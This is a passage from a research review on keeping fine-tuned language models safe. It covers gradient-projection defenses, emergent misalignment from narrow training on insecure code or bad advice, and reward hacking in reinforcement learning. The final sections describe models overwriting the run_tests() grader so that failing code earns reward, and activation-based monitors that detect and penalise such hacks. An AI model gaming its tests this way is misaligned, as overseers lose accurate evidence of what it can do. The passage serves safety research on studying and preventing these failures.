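The derivation assumes that the starting model already gives the ideal responses with exactly the right probabilities. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough, that the damage near the starting point is at least the quadratic expression minus a cubic error. They also assume smooth functions and continuous gradient descent, without the rescaling that Adam applies. The result applies only in a small region around the starting model, so it describes early training. It also doesn't apply at the very start unless the initial projection is exactly zero, because a projection of size ε adds drift of order εt, which exceeds ½γt² until t reaches about 2ε/γ.

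The proof also has a gap, so as written it doesn't establish fourth-power growth. Its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error that can be as large as a constant times t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

It can be repaired in a special case. Suppose the first step leaves the probabilities of all responses to safety prompts unchanged to first order. The cubic term along that step must then be zero, because a model that starts at the optimum can't have negative damage. Damage begins at fourth order, and its size depends on both the coupling and the curvature of the model's log-probabilities. The curvature can add to the coupling or cancel it, so a positive γ doesn't guarantee damage.

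Rotation of the sensitive subspace during training raises a similar issue. Springer and colleagues describe the resulting corrections as minor, but one of them grows as t², as the drift does. Their result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh this correction.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments test the low-rank assumption and a measure of overlap, but not the growth law. Springer and colleagues estimated F separately for each weight matrix, using 100 safe answers and compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, partly because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

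They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each finished weight update. A language model rated the harmfulness of the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, Llama's harmfulness rose from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 on three harmless datasets. It rose to 3.65 on bad medical advice, 3.82 on risky financial advice and 4.51 on openly harmful answers. The overlap scores were also clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the harmless data.

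The overlap score did worse on the cases the theory is meant to explain. One dataset consisted of 100 ordinary instruction examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. It raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but its overlap score didn't clearly stand out from those of the harmless datasets. Training on math raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, even though the harmless datasets had low overlap scores. With LoRA, there was no clear relation between overlap and harmfulness. Training on math didn't always increase harmfulness, since Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on it, about the same as before.

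Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they think would take too much computation, or track whether damage grew as t⁴. Their score is computed from the finished update, so it can flag a model before safety testing but not before training. The paper gives a plausible mechanism by which low initial overlap could mislead, but little direct evidence that this mechanism causes the observed failures.

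### When a fixed projection goes stale

Springer and colleagues claim that projecting updates away from the sensitive subspace gives only temporary protection unless the projection tracks changes in that subspace. Their theorems don't show this, because they describe training without projection. In the two-parameter example, the coupling still pushes updates toward y, but deleting the y-component of every step keeps y at zero forever.

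A fixed projection can fail if the sensitive direction itself turns. If the damage is instead ½λ(y + ½kx²)², the sensitive direction at the origin is still y, so a projection measured there still keeps y at zero. But x keeps growing, so the damage is λk²t⁴/8, which grows as the fourth power of t, as before. Away from the origin, the sensitive direction is (kx, 1). Re-measuring it continuously and projecting it out keeps y + ½kx² at zero, so there is no damage. Curvature is therefore a reason to re-measure only to the extent that the sensitive directions turn during the run.

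### Orthogonal gradient projection for safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested both fixed and re-measured projections, with the roles of safety and capability reversed. They trained models to be safer and tried to protect their general abilities. Their method, OGPSA, works as follows:

1. Every K steps, compute the gradient of the loss on each of a few small reference datasets. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
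2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors by subtracting from each one its components along the others already processed. Drop any that are nearly redundant. The remaining vectors form the columns of a matrix U.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient g and replace it with g − UUᵀg.
4. Update the model with the result.

To first order, the projected step leaves the reference losses unchanged, and it improves safety more than any other step of the same length that leaves them unchanged. Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA removes the shared component even when that component would have improved the reference abilities.

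The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on about 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, and WildChat measures the share of toxic requests that the model refuses. SimpleQA tests factual recall, IFEval tests instruction following, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all five benchmarks.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
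|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

For Qwen, the projection preserved instruction following almost completely, with little loss of safety. For Llama, it recovered more than half of the lost instruction following, but the refusal rate for toxic requests was 14 points lower than with ordinary training.

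Sun and colleagues summarize the benefit as a rise in average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 points of Qwen's 8.8-point improvement. For Llama, it accounts for more than the whole improvement, because results on the other nine benchmarks got slightly worse overall. The instruction-following scores are better evidence that the method works.

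### Fixed against refreshed subspaces

Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen with a subspace that they measured once and never updated:

| Training | Projection | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
| Supervised | Never refreshed | 89.0 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 73.3 |
| Supervised | Every 30 steps | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| DPO | None | 63.6 | 1.6 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
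| DPO | Never refreshed | 65.1 | 1.5 | 60.8 | 74.9 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.4 | 63.4 | 72.8 |
| DPO | Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.5 | 59.9 | 72.4 |

On factual recall and instruction following, the fixed projection was hardly better than no projection, and refreshing it restored most of the benefit. With batches of 128, the DPO run had only about 80 steps and the supervised run about 235, so the original directions seem to have stopped being useful quickly.

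These results fit the idea that the directions turn during training, but they don't isolate that effect. Each refresh uses both the current model and a new batch of reference examples, so a refreshed projection also protects performance on more data over a run. Computing gradients on new batches with the original model would separate the two effects. The fixed subspace also gave the best MMLU scores, and Sun and colleagues report no error bars.

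However, a projection can work without being refreshed. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) computed theirs once, before training. They ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, math and code through the original model and collected the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix K. During reinforcement learning for safety, they projected the gradients so that each weight update ΔW satisfied ΔW K = 0, which leaves the layer's outputs on those examples unchanged.

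If every layer satisfies this equation, each layer passes the same vectors to the next as before, and the network gives the same outputs on the recorded examples. The equation has no error term that grows with the size of the update, so this holds however far the weights move, and curvature can't undo it. In practice, the protection is approximate because Niu and colleagues treat small eigenvalues of KKᵀ as zero, and it may not extend to other examples.

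The method still reduced harmful answers in both models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while its accuracy on competition math barely changed, from 74.8% to 75.1%. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but its instruction-following score also fell by about three points. Protecting more examples leaves less room for safety learning. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of recorded examples from 500 to 2,000, general performance improved and safety declined.

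The difference from OGPSA's fixed subspace probably comes from what each projection holds constant. OGPSA removes two gradient directions, which describe how the reference losses change after a small step from one particular model. Niu and colleagues' projection removes every update that would change the layers' outputs on the recorded inputs, and this set of updates doesn't depend on the current weights.

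### Gradient surgery during fine-tuning

SafeGrad, a method from Yi and colleagues, aims to preserve a model's safety while it learns a user's task, the same setting as the curvature argument. At every step, it computes a task gradient and an alignment gradient, using 100 trusted safety examples for the alignment gradient. If the cosine between the two gradients is negative, it removes the task gradient's component along the alignment gradient, as PCGrad does. It then adds the full alignment gradient to the update.

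Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for user data that contains some harmful examples. The cosine between the two gradients fell from 0.02 on harmless data to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. When 5% to 25% of the data was harmful, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to an average of 49.4% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment classification, compared with 4.0% after SafeGrad. Task accuracy was 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad. On grade-school math, SafeGrad reduced unsafe answers from 33.2% to 3.8% and raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2%.

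SafeGrad's alignment loss is also part of the reason, along with projection. This loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the current model's output probabilities on safety prompts have moved from the original model's. Near the starting point, it is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, so its gradient is FΔ. A step that reduces the loss pulls the model back along the sensitive directions in which it has drifted. Ordinary projection only tries to prevent drift, but this loss also corrects it, including drift caused by curvature.

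The results suggest that the corrective term matters. With 20% harmful data, models trained with SafeGrad gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time when it used the KL loss, and 11.7% when it trained on safe example answers instead. Mixing safe examples into the user's data without SafeGrad resulted in 32.7% unsafe answers, but this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of projection alone, because SafeGrad also gives the safety examples much more weight.

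Seth and colleagues found that SafeGrad also worked well on harmless data, in an entry that their library groups with another defense, Vaccine. After training on legal text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests with the defense and 52% without it. The original model refused 80%, so the defense must have added safety training as well as preventing interference.

Several other defenses in the same comparison barely improved on unprotected fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one of them, AsFT, as constraining each update relative to a safety subspace. AsFT may have done poorly because its safety directions were out of date. But Lisa, which keeps returning to safety examples during training, also barely helped, so fresh safety data is evidently not enough without a good way to use it.

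Conflict also seems to recur throughout training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products between task and safety gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Its method checks for conflict at each step and randomly selects which of the two gradients to project so that it doesn't consistently favor one objective.

### Whether the successes answer the curvature argument

The successful methods don't show that low initial overlap is reassuring. OGPSA and SafeGrad both measure gradients repeatedly, which is the exception that Springer and colleagues allow, and SafeGrad also corrects drift. OGPSA's weak results with a fixed subspace are the best available evidence that an initial measurement can become outdated. But Niu and colleagues' fixed projection succeeded, which is evidence against the stronger claim that curvature makes every fixed projection fail. A constraint on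 the model's outputs can remain effective for a whole run, even though a constraint based on one gradient may not.

All these methods rely on examples of the behavior they protect. Yi and colleagues needed as few as 20 safety examples, which they had before training began. If a model discovers an exploit halfway through reinforcement learning, there are no examples of it at the start, so a low cosine measured then would be of little use for learning about the exploit.

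## Narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that its training examples never demonstrate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The code had flaws such as SQL injection vulnerabilities, which no comment mentioned. Nadaf recounts that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

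Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the requests presented nearly the same code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain it. Nadaf distinguishes two explanations. In the first, bad answers are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and training shifts a general representation of the author that affects answers on every topic. In the second, the gradient for the narrow task happens to include directions that also govern other behavior, and broad misalignment is a side effect. The first explanation predicts that recklessness in one domain is already linked to recklessness in another before fine-tuning starts.

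Emergent misalignment is a useful test of whether two behaviors learned together can be separated, because a model learns both the narrow behavior and the broad one from the same examples, much as it can learn both a skill and an exploit from the same reward. Most later experiments fine-tune models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, which cause more misalignment than insecure code does. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

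According to Nadaf, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. Much of the evidence on the effect's geometry comes from a single model family, Qwen2.5.

### A common direction across different bad lessons

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on several narrow datasets. For each resulting model, they computed a misalignment direction as the difference in mean hidden states between misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf reports that the cosine similarities between these directions exceeded 0.8 in all but four layers. Deleting one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Deleting the same direction from two models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

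The fine-tuned models also seem to use some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the hidden state along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of a model's top five heads with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% for finance, from 42% to 11% for sports and from 39% to 23% for medicine. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. However, the test used only nine prompts.

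The directions' apparent similarity depends on how one measures the angle between them. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared directions in Qwen2.5-32B before and after whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that no direction dominates just because activations vary more along it. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The closest pair after whitening, code and medicine, had a cosine of 0.27, while repeated training runs on the same code data gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The directions from different kinds of bad training data therefore have something in common, but treating them as a single direction overstates their similarity, at least in this model.

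### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that models trained on bad advice become broadly misaligned, instead of learning only the bad advice, because the general solution is easier to reach. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary of the finding, the broad solution has lower loss and is more stable.

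Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had lower training loss and better alignment on unrelated questions than the other. The largest such advantage shrank as they added evaluation questions, and they found no run that was clearly narrower at a similar loss. This is evidence that changing the schedule is not enough, but other methods might still reach a narrow solution.

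Drake and Eberstadt found less broad misalignment from insecure-code fine-tuning when they trained more of the model. With LoRA at rank 1, 10.4% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's answers were broadly misaligned. At rank 64 the rate was 1.3%, and when they trained all the parameters it was about 0.3%, although the model still learned to write insecure code. They suggest that a small adapter relies on an existing misalignment direction because it lacks the capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code. Rank isn't the only possible cause, since the rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss than the rank-1 adapters. The result also doesn't extend to all data, since bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned even with full fine-tuning.

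To see why the datasets differ, they measured how the training loss changed when they pushed the hidden states along the misalignment direction. Before training, a push toward misalignment reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. The slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of this effect was not specific to insecurity. After full fine-tuning on each dataset, the slopes had the following magnitudes:

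| Training data | Loss slope along the misalignment direction | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slope ranks the four datasets correctly, while ranking them by how openly harmful they look would not work, since the sports advice was the most explicit. But a random ranking of four datasets would be right one time in 24, and most of these results come from single runs. The slopes also come from models that had finished training, so they help explain the outcome but couldn't have predicted it.

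A model can also learn the task and the misalignment at different times. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early usually avoided emergent misalignment completely while keeping over 90% of task performance. Medical advice was an exception, because the misalignment appeared early and they could not separate it from learning the task.

### Extracting a persona subspace before training

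The experiments so far derive their directions from models that are already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a relevant structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The extraction has four steps:

1. Generate an answer to a user's question under a neutral system prompt.
2. Run the model on that answer twice, first after a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and then after one that describes the writer as careful and cautious. Keep the tokens of the answer identical.
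3. Average the hidden states over the answer's tokens in each run, and subtract the careful average from the reckless one.
4. Do this for 12 questions and 24 middle layers, which gives 288 difference vectors, and keep their top four singular directions.

The answer is the same both times, so the difference comes from the system prompts, mainly from what they say about the writer. Nadaf calls the result a persona subspace and extracted one each for medicine, finance, sports and code. The average overlap between two subspaces was 0.513, or 657 times chance, and the six pairs ranged only from 0.479 to 0.545.

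That ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because any contrast that means much the same thing in every domain will score highly. Nadaf ran the same procedure with contrasting writing styles, such as formal and casual, and with contrasting topics. The style subspaces had an average overlap of 0.801, more than 1,000 times chance, and the topic subspaces had 0.455, nearly 600 times chance.

A better test is whether the persona subspace merely captures style. Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of contrast. The persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic. Most of it therefore lies outside the other two, although 0.182 is still more than 100 times the overlap expected by chance. This is good evidence that the model already represents reckless authors similarly across domains, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on bad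 advice uses that representation.

### What the first training step forecasts

To connect fine-tuning with broad misalignment, Nadaf assembled 195 pairs of answers to questions outside the training data, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. Three published misaligned models generated the candidate answers, and a judge model's scores determined which could serve as the misaligned or the aligned one. The margin for a pair is

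M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer),

so its gradient is the direction in parameter space that most quickly favors the misaligned answer. Nadaf then computed the cosine between this gradient and the first Adam step on various training texts:

| What the first step trains on | Cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| The misaligned test answers themselves | 0.073 |
| Insecure code, scrambled so that answers no longer match prompts | 0.0316 |
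| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Secure code | about 0.018 |
| Insecure code presented as teaching material | about 0.018 |
| Nothing (a random direction) | 0.0000029 |

A random direction is too weak a baseline. Insecure code exceeds it by a factor of about 6,600, but harmless chat exceeds it by a factor of about 8,000, so exceeding chance is not specific evidence of danger. Nadaf doesn't know what all the texts have in common. One possibility is a shared answer format, which Kim and colleagues found makes gradients overlap.

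The comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material does bear on intent. The difference in cosine was only 0.0014, but it had the expected sign in 69% of 75 groups of related prompts. Nadaf could detect it because the two cosines were correlated at 0.99 across the groups, so subtracting one from the other removed nearly all the variation between prompts. An exploit could likewise produce a small but real difference that is visible only against a closely matched training set.

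Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on both versions and measured how far the margin moved. The first-step readings predicted which groups of prompts would show the largest shifts, with the correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 mentioned earlier. This relationship already held by step 20.

However, readings from one dataset predicted the movement caused by the other nearly as well, so the forecast was not specific to the dataset. By step 375, the average margin had risen by 39.5 for insecure code and 35.0 for the teaching version (in natural-log units), which agrees with the small difference at the first step. But models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the teaching version, the reverse of the original finding. These rates are low and the judge is coarse, so the reversal may not be meaningful. The first step predicted the change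 in margin well, but it did not predict which dataset would cause more visible misbehavior.

### Removing the subspace during training

The projection experiment described earlier gives stronger evidence that the persona subspace matters. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice while deleting the subspace from every token's hidden states at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48. Nadaf stopped the deletion before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned without access to the subspace. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Deleting a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%.

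The random control has two limitations. Nadaf drew only one random subspace, and the model's activations have a much larger component in the persona subspace than in a random one, so deleting any heavily used subspace might have a larger effect. Nadaf did rule out the possibility that the projection works by damaging the model's ordinary assistant character. The persona subspace had a cosine of 0.565 with a direction associated with that character, but misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf first removed the component along that direction from the subspace. The model's average coherence score also rose, from 85.9 to 96.3.

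The model lost the narrow behavior. Adherence, the share of finance answers that gave the kind of bad advice in the training data, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had decided in advance to count a loss of more than five points as a failure.

Nadaf cautions that adherence is not an independent measure, because it uses the same alignment score as broad misalignment, with a threshold of 50 instead of 30 and questions from the training domain. An intervention that raises alignment scores on every topic must reduce adherence to bad advice. It must also preserve adherence to good advice, so the perfect score of a model trained on harmless data under the same projection is not evidence that the projection spares narrow skills. The experiment doesn't show whether the projection removes a structure specific to misalignment or the ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf had a test of whether a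 model can still play such a character on request, but did not run it on this model. An experiment with coding exploits avoids the problem of using one score for both measures if the experimenters measure the skill with sound unit tests and count the exploits separately.

When Nadaf deleted the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%. So the model needed the subspace to learn the broad behavior, but the behavior only partly depended on it afterward.

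### Why filtering the gradient did nothing

Nadaf applied the same projection to the gradients of the two kinds of weight matrix that write most directly into the hidden state. Misalignment was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it, and adherence was 0.819 and 0.801. (The adherence of 0.902 in the activation experiment is not the right comparison here, because those models had adapters on seven kinds of matrix.)

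Filtering the gradient stops the trained matrices from learning to write along the persona directions, but other parts of the network can still produce a component along them. Suppose u is a persona direction, w is perpendicular to it, and a later layer already converts w into u. Training can make an earlier layer write more of w, because the filter only removes gradient components along u, and the later layer then converts that w into u. Projecting the hidden states removes the component along u at the chosen layers, regardless of which part of the network produced it.

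Soligo, Turner and colleagues' 2025 experiments provide evidence that later layers can convert a different direction into the misalignment direction. Nadaf reports that the direction a rank-1 adapter wrote into the hidden state had a cosine of 0.04 with the misalignment direction, but by layer 40 the resulting differences in the hidden state had a cosine of 0.42 with it. Deleting the misalignment direction from the adapter's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%.

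Nadaf also tried the opposite filter, which kept only the part of each gradient inside the persona subspace. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, with an adherence of 0.507, so updates within the subspace can teach some of both behaviors but aren't necessary for either. Nadaf concludes that the model reads the disposition through the subspace while training writes it in other directions. This is plausible, but Nadaf did not measure how the subspace overlaps with the main weight directions that misaligned models share. All of these measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA.

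### Looking for the behavior in finished weights

If training produces a behavior indirectly, comparing the finished weight update with a known activation direction may miss it. Nadaf found that the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change in published misaligned models, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. In a separate test, Nadaf projected the subspace out of the weights and then added a persona direction to the hidden states. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model.

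Drake and Eberstadt found that after LoRA training on insecure code, the weight update's squared projection onto their misalignment direction was 3.7 times chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. Secure code is the more informative baseline, and the projection for insecure code was only about twice as large. This signal disappeared when they instead used a persona vector built without data from misaligned models, although adding that vector to a model's hidden states caused misalignment.

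When overlap is measured from the change in activations, the sign of the cosine can depend on the text used. On the answers that Drake and Eberstadt used to define the misalignment direction, LoRA training on insecure code moved the instruct model toward the direction, with a cosine of 0.11, and full fine-tuning moved it away, with a cosine of −0.10. On a separate set of answers, both methods moved the model away, but full fine-tuning moved it further, so the order of the two methods stayed the same.

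Without choosing a behavior in advance, *Watch the Weights* (2025) treats the leading left singular vectors of the weight update, the u's in the decomposition introduced earlier, as directions for whatever fine-tuning has taught. While the model runs, a monitor records the range of cosines between the hidden states and each vector, and values outside the normal range signal unusual behavior. Subtracting a vector from the hidden states can also steer the model back toward its earlier behavior. The method is useful when a developer doesn't know what a model has learned, but a leading vector could contain a skill and an exploit if one update teaches both.

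### Interventions that kept the narrow behavior

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent most emergent misalignment without losing the narrow behavior. They deleted selected directions from the hidden states during training and tested the model without the deletion, as Nadaf later did. They identified candidate directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or with sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many narrower features. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

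A person's choice of directions made the separation possible. According to Nadaf, deleting the leading principal components without interpreting them first also removed the misalignment, but it destroyed performance on the intended task. The method also needs a completed misaligned fine-tune to find the directions. Developers who can change the training data may have an easier option, since Casademunt and colleagues got the same result by adding 100 harmless examples.

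Drake and Eberstadt got a similar separation by deleting a single misalignment direction. Deleting it left 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% with the random deletion. They also described the insecure code in the training prompts as a legitimate security exercise, much like the original educational control. This cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to zero, but the share of code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%.

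Insecure code may be easier to separate than bad advice, because a model can write flawed code without adopting a generally reckless character. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, succeeded with bad advice too. Using a pretrained sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they looked for features whose activity changed most during harmful fine-tuning. They then tested these features by adding them to or subtracting them from the hidden states, and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalized these features only for moving further in the misaligned direction than in the original model:

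penalty = λ × (excess movement toward misalignment)²,

summed over the features and averaged over the tokens of the answers. Normal use of a feature therefore costs nothing.

At one penalty strength, Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduced broad misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of narrow data, while adherence to the narrow behavior fell by only 4%. Penalizing random features had little or no effect. Features found with financial advice also worked for the other domains. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments also reduced broad misalignment while keeping narrow bad advice, so the loss of the narrow behavior in Nadaf's experiment was not inevitable. Nadaf deleted whole subspaces at three layers, including their normal activity, whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu limited increases in a few features at one layer. This could explain the different outcomes, but the models and measures of adherence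 also differed.

The gentler constraint was less durable. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It still returned when they froze all the layers after the penalized one. They searched that layer again and found other features that could cause misalignment, so training had apparently bypassed the original 20. Penalizing the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment was still only 0.02% after a second epoch, but the narrow behavior was still absent.

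Subtracting a misalignment direction during training can make misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of this direction from the hidden states during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter one, while subtracting a random direction did not increase them. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the subtraction. If fitting the data requires a component of 2 along the direction and the experimenter subtracts 4, the weights must produce 6, and all 6 remain once the subtraction stops. A projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights produce, so it creates no pressure to overshoot.

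## Hack directions in coding tasks with an exploitable grader

The bad-advice experiments trained models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own examples, so researchers have to find the hacks among rollouts that earned the same reward as honest solutions. Two sets of experiments tried to do this with activation directions, using models trained on LeetCode problems that could overwrite the function that tested their code. Wu and Tang found a direction that identified the hacks almost perfectly, and used it to suppress them. In a smaller independent experiment, similar directions recognized hacks poorly, and an irrelevant direction could appear to work as well as the real one.

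### How hacking took over

Wu and Tang observed three phases of training. For about the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote `run_tests()`, but with assertions that the model's own code then failed, so the rewrites earned no extra reward. From then until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements, and hacks soon dominated. The same pattern appeared in both models and across five random seeds.

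Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of honest reward. When they trained on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did. They also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made hacking take over sooner in both models.

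In GRPO, honest successes reduce the weight given to a hack. If a fraction p of a group earns the full reward of 3.5 and the rest earn 0.5, each rollout with the full reward has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). A single hack among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.9 if every honest attempt fails, but only 1 if seven of them succeed. The same exploit therefore gets almost four times the weight when the problems are too hard, even though its gradient direction is the same.

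Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found the same effect with Qwen3-4B on a similar LeetCode benchmark. All ten runs without a monitor ended up hacking on hard problems, of which the model could initially solve 20%. Only six did on an easier set, of which it could initially solve 49%. Across their experiments, hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier set.

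### What the shortcut direction detects

Wu and Tang computed their shortcut direction from the differences between paired sentences, using layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. In one pair, a worker whose metric counts closed support tickets plans either to close them without fixing anything or to fix the underlying problem. The direction was also relevant to code, since the rollouts' average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate in the hackable environment but stayed flat in runs without access to the test function.

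The score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance. These controls are a stricter test than random vectors because they also come from real differences between texts. Their near-chance results make it unlikely that the shortcut direction just tracks longer or differently formatted answers.

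Wu and Tang used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. Both directions ranked all 20 held-out sentence pairs correctly, as the shortcut direction did, but tracked hacking much less closely. So a direction's accuracy on the kind of sentences that define it is a poor guide to whether hacks will activate it. In related work on steering, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviors, the distance between positive and negative examples along a direction had almost no relation to how well the direction controlled the behavior.

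All three directions were also stable. Wu and Tang recomputed them after training, both for models that had access to the test function and for models that did not. Every recomputed direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, which justifies using the original as a probe throughout an ordinary run. But the cosine was equally high for a Phi model that hacked 2.5% of the time and one that hacked 99.9% of the time, so it cannot be used to tell whether a model has learned the exploit.

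### Advantage Modification

To suppress hacking, Wu and Tang reduce the reward of rollouts with high shortcut scores before GRPO computes the advantages. They call this Advantage Modification. If sᵢ is the shortcut score of rollout i, they first standardize it within the group:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of s) / max(standard deviation of s, 0.1).

Rollouts with a positive z then lose reward in one of two ways:

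additive: rᵢ′ = rᵢ − αzᵢ

multiplicative: rᵢ′ = rᵢ(1 − α / (1 + e^(−zᵢ))).

Rollouts with a z of zero or below keep their original reward. The main experiments used α = 2.

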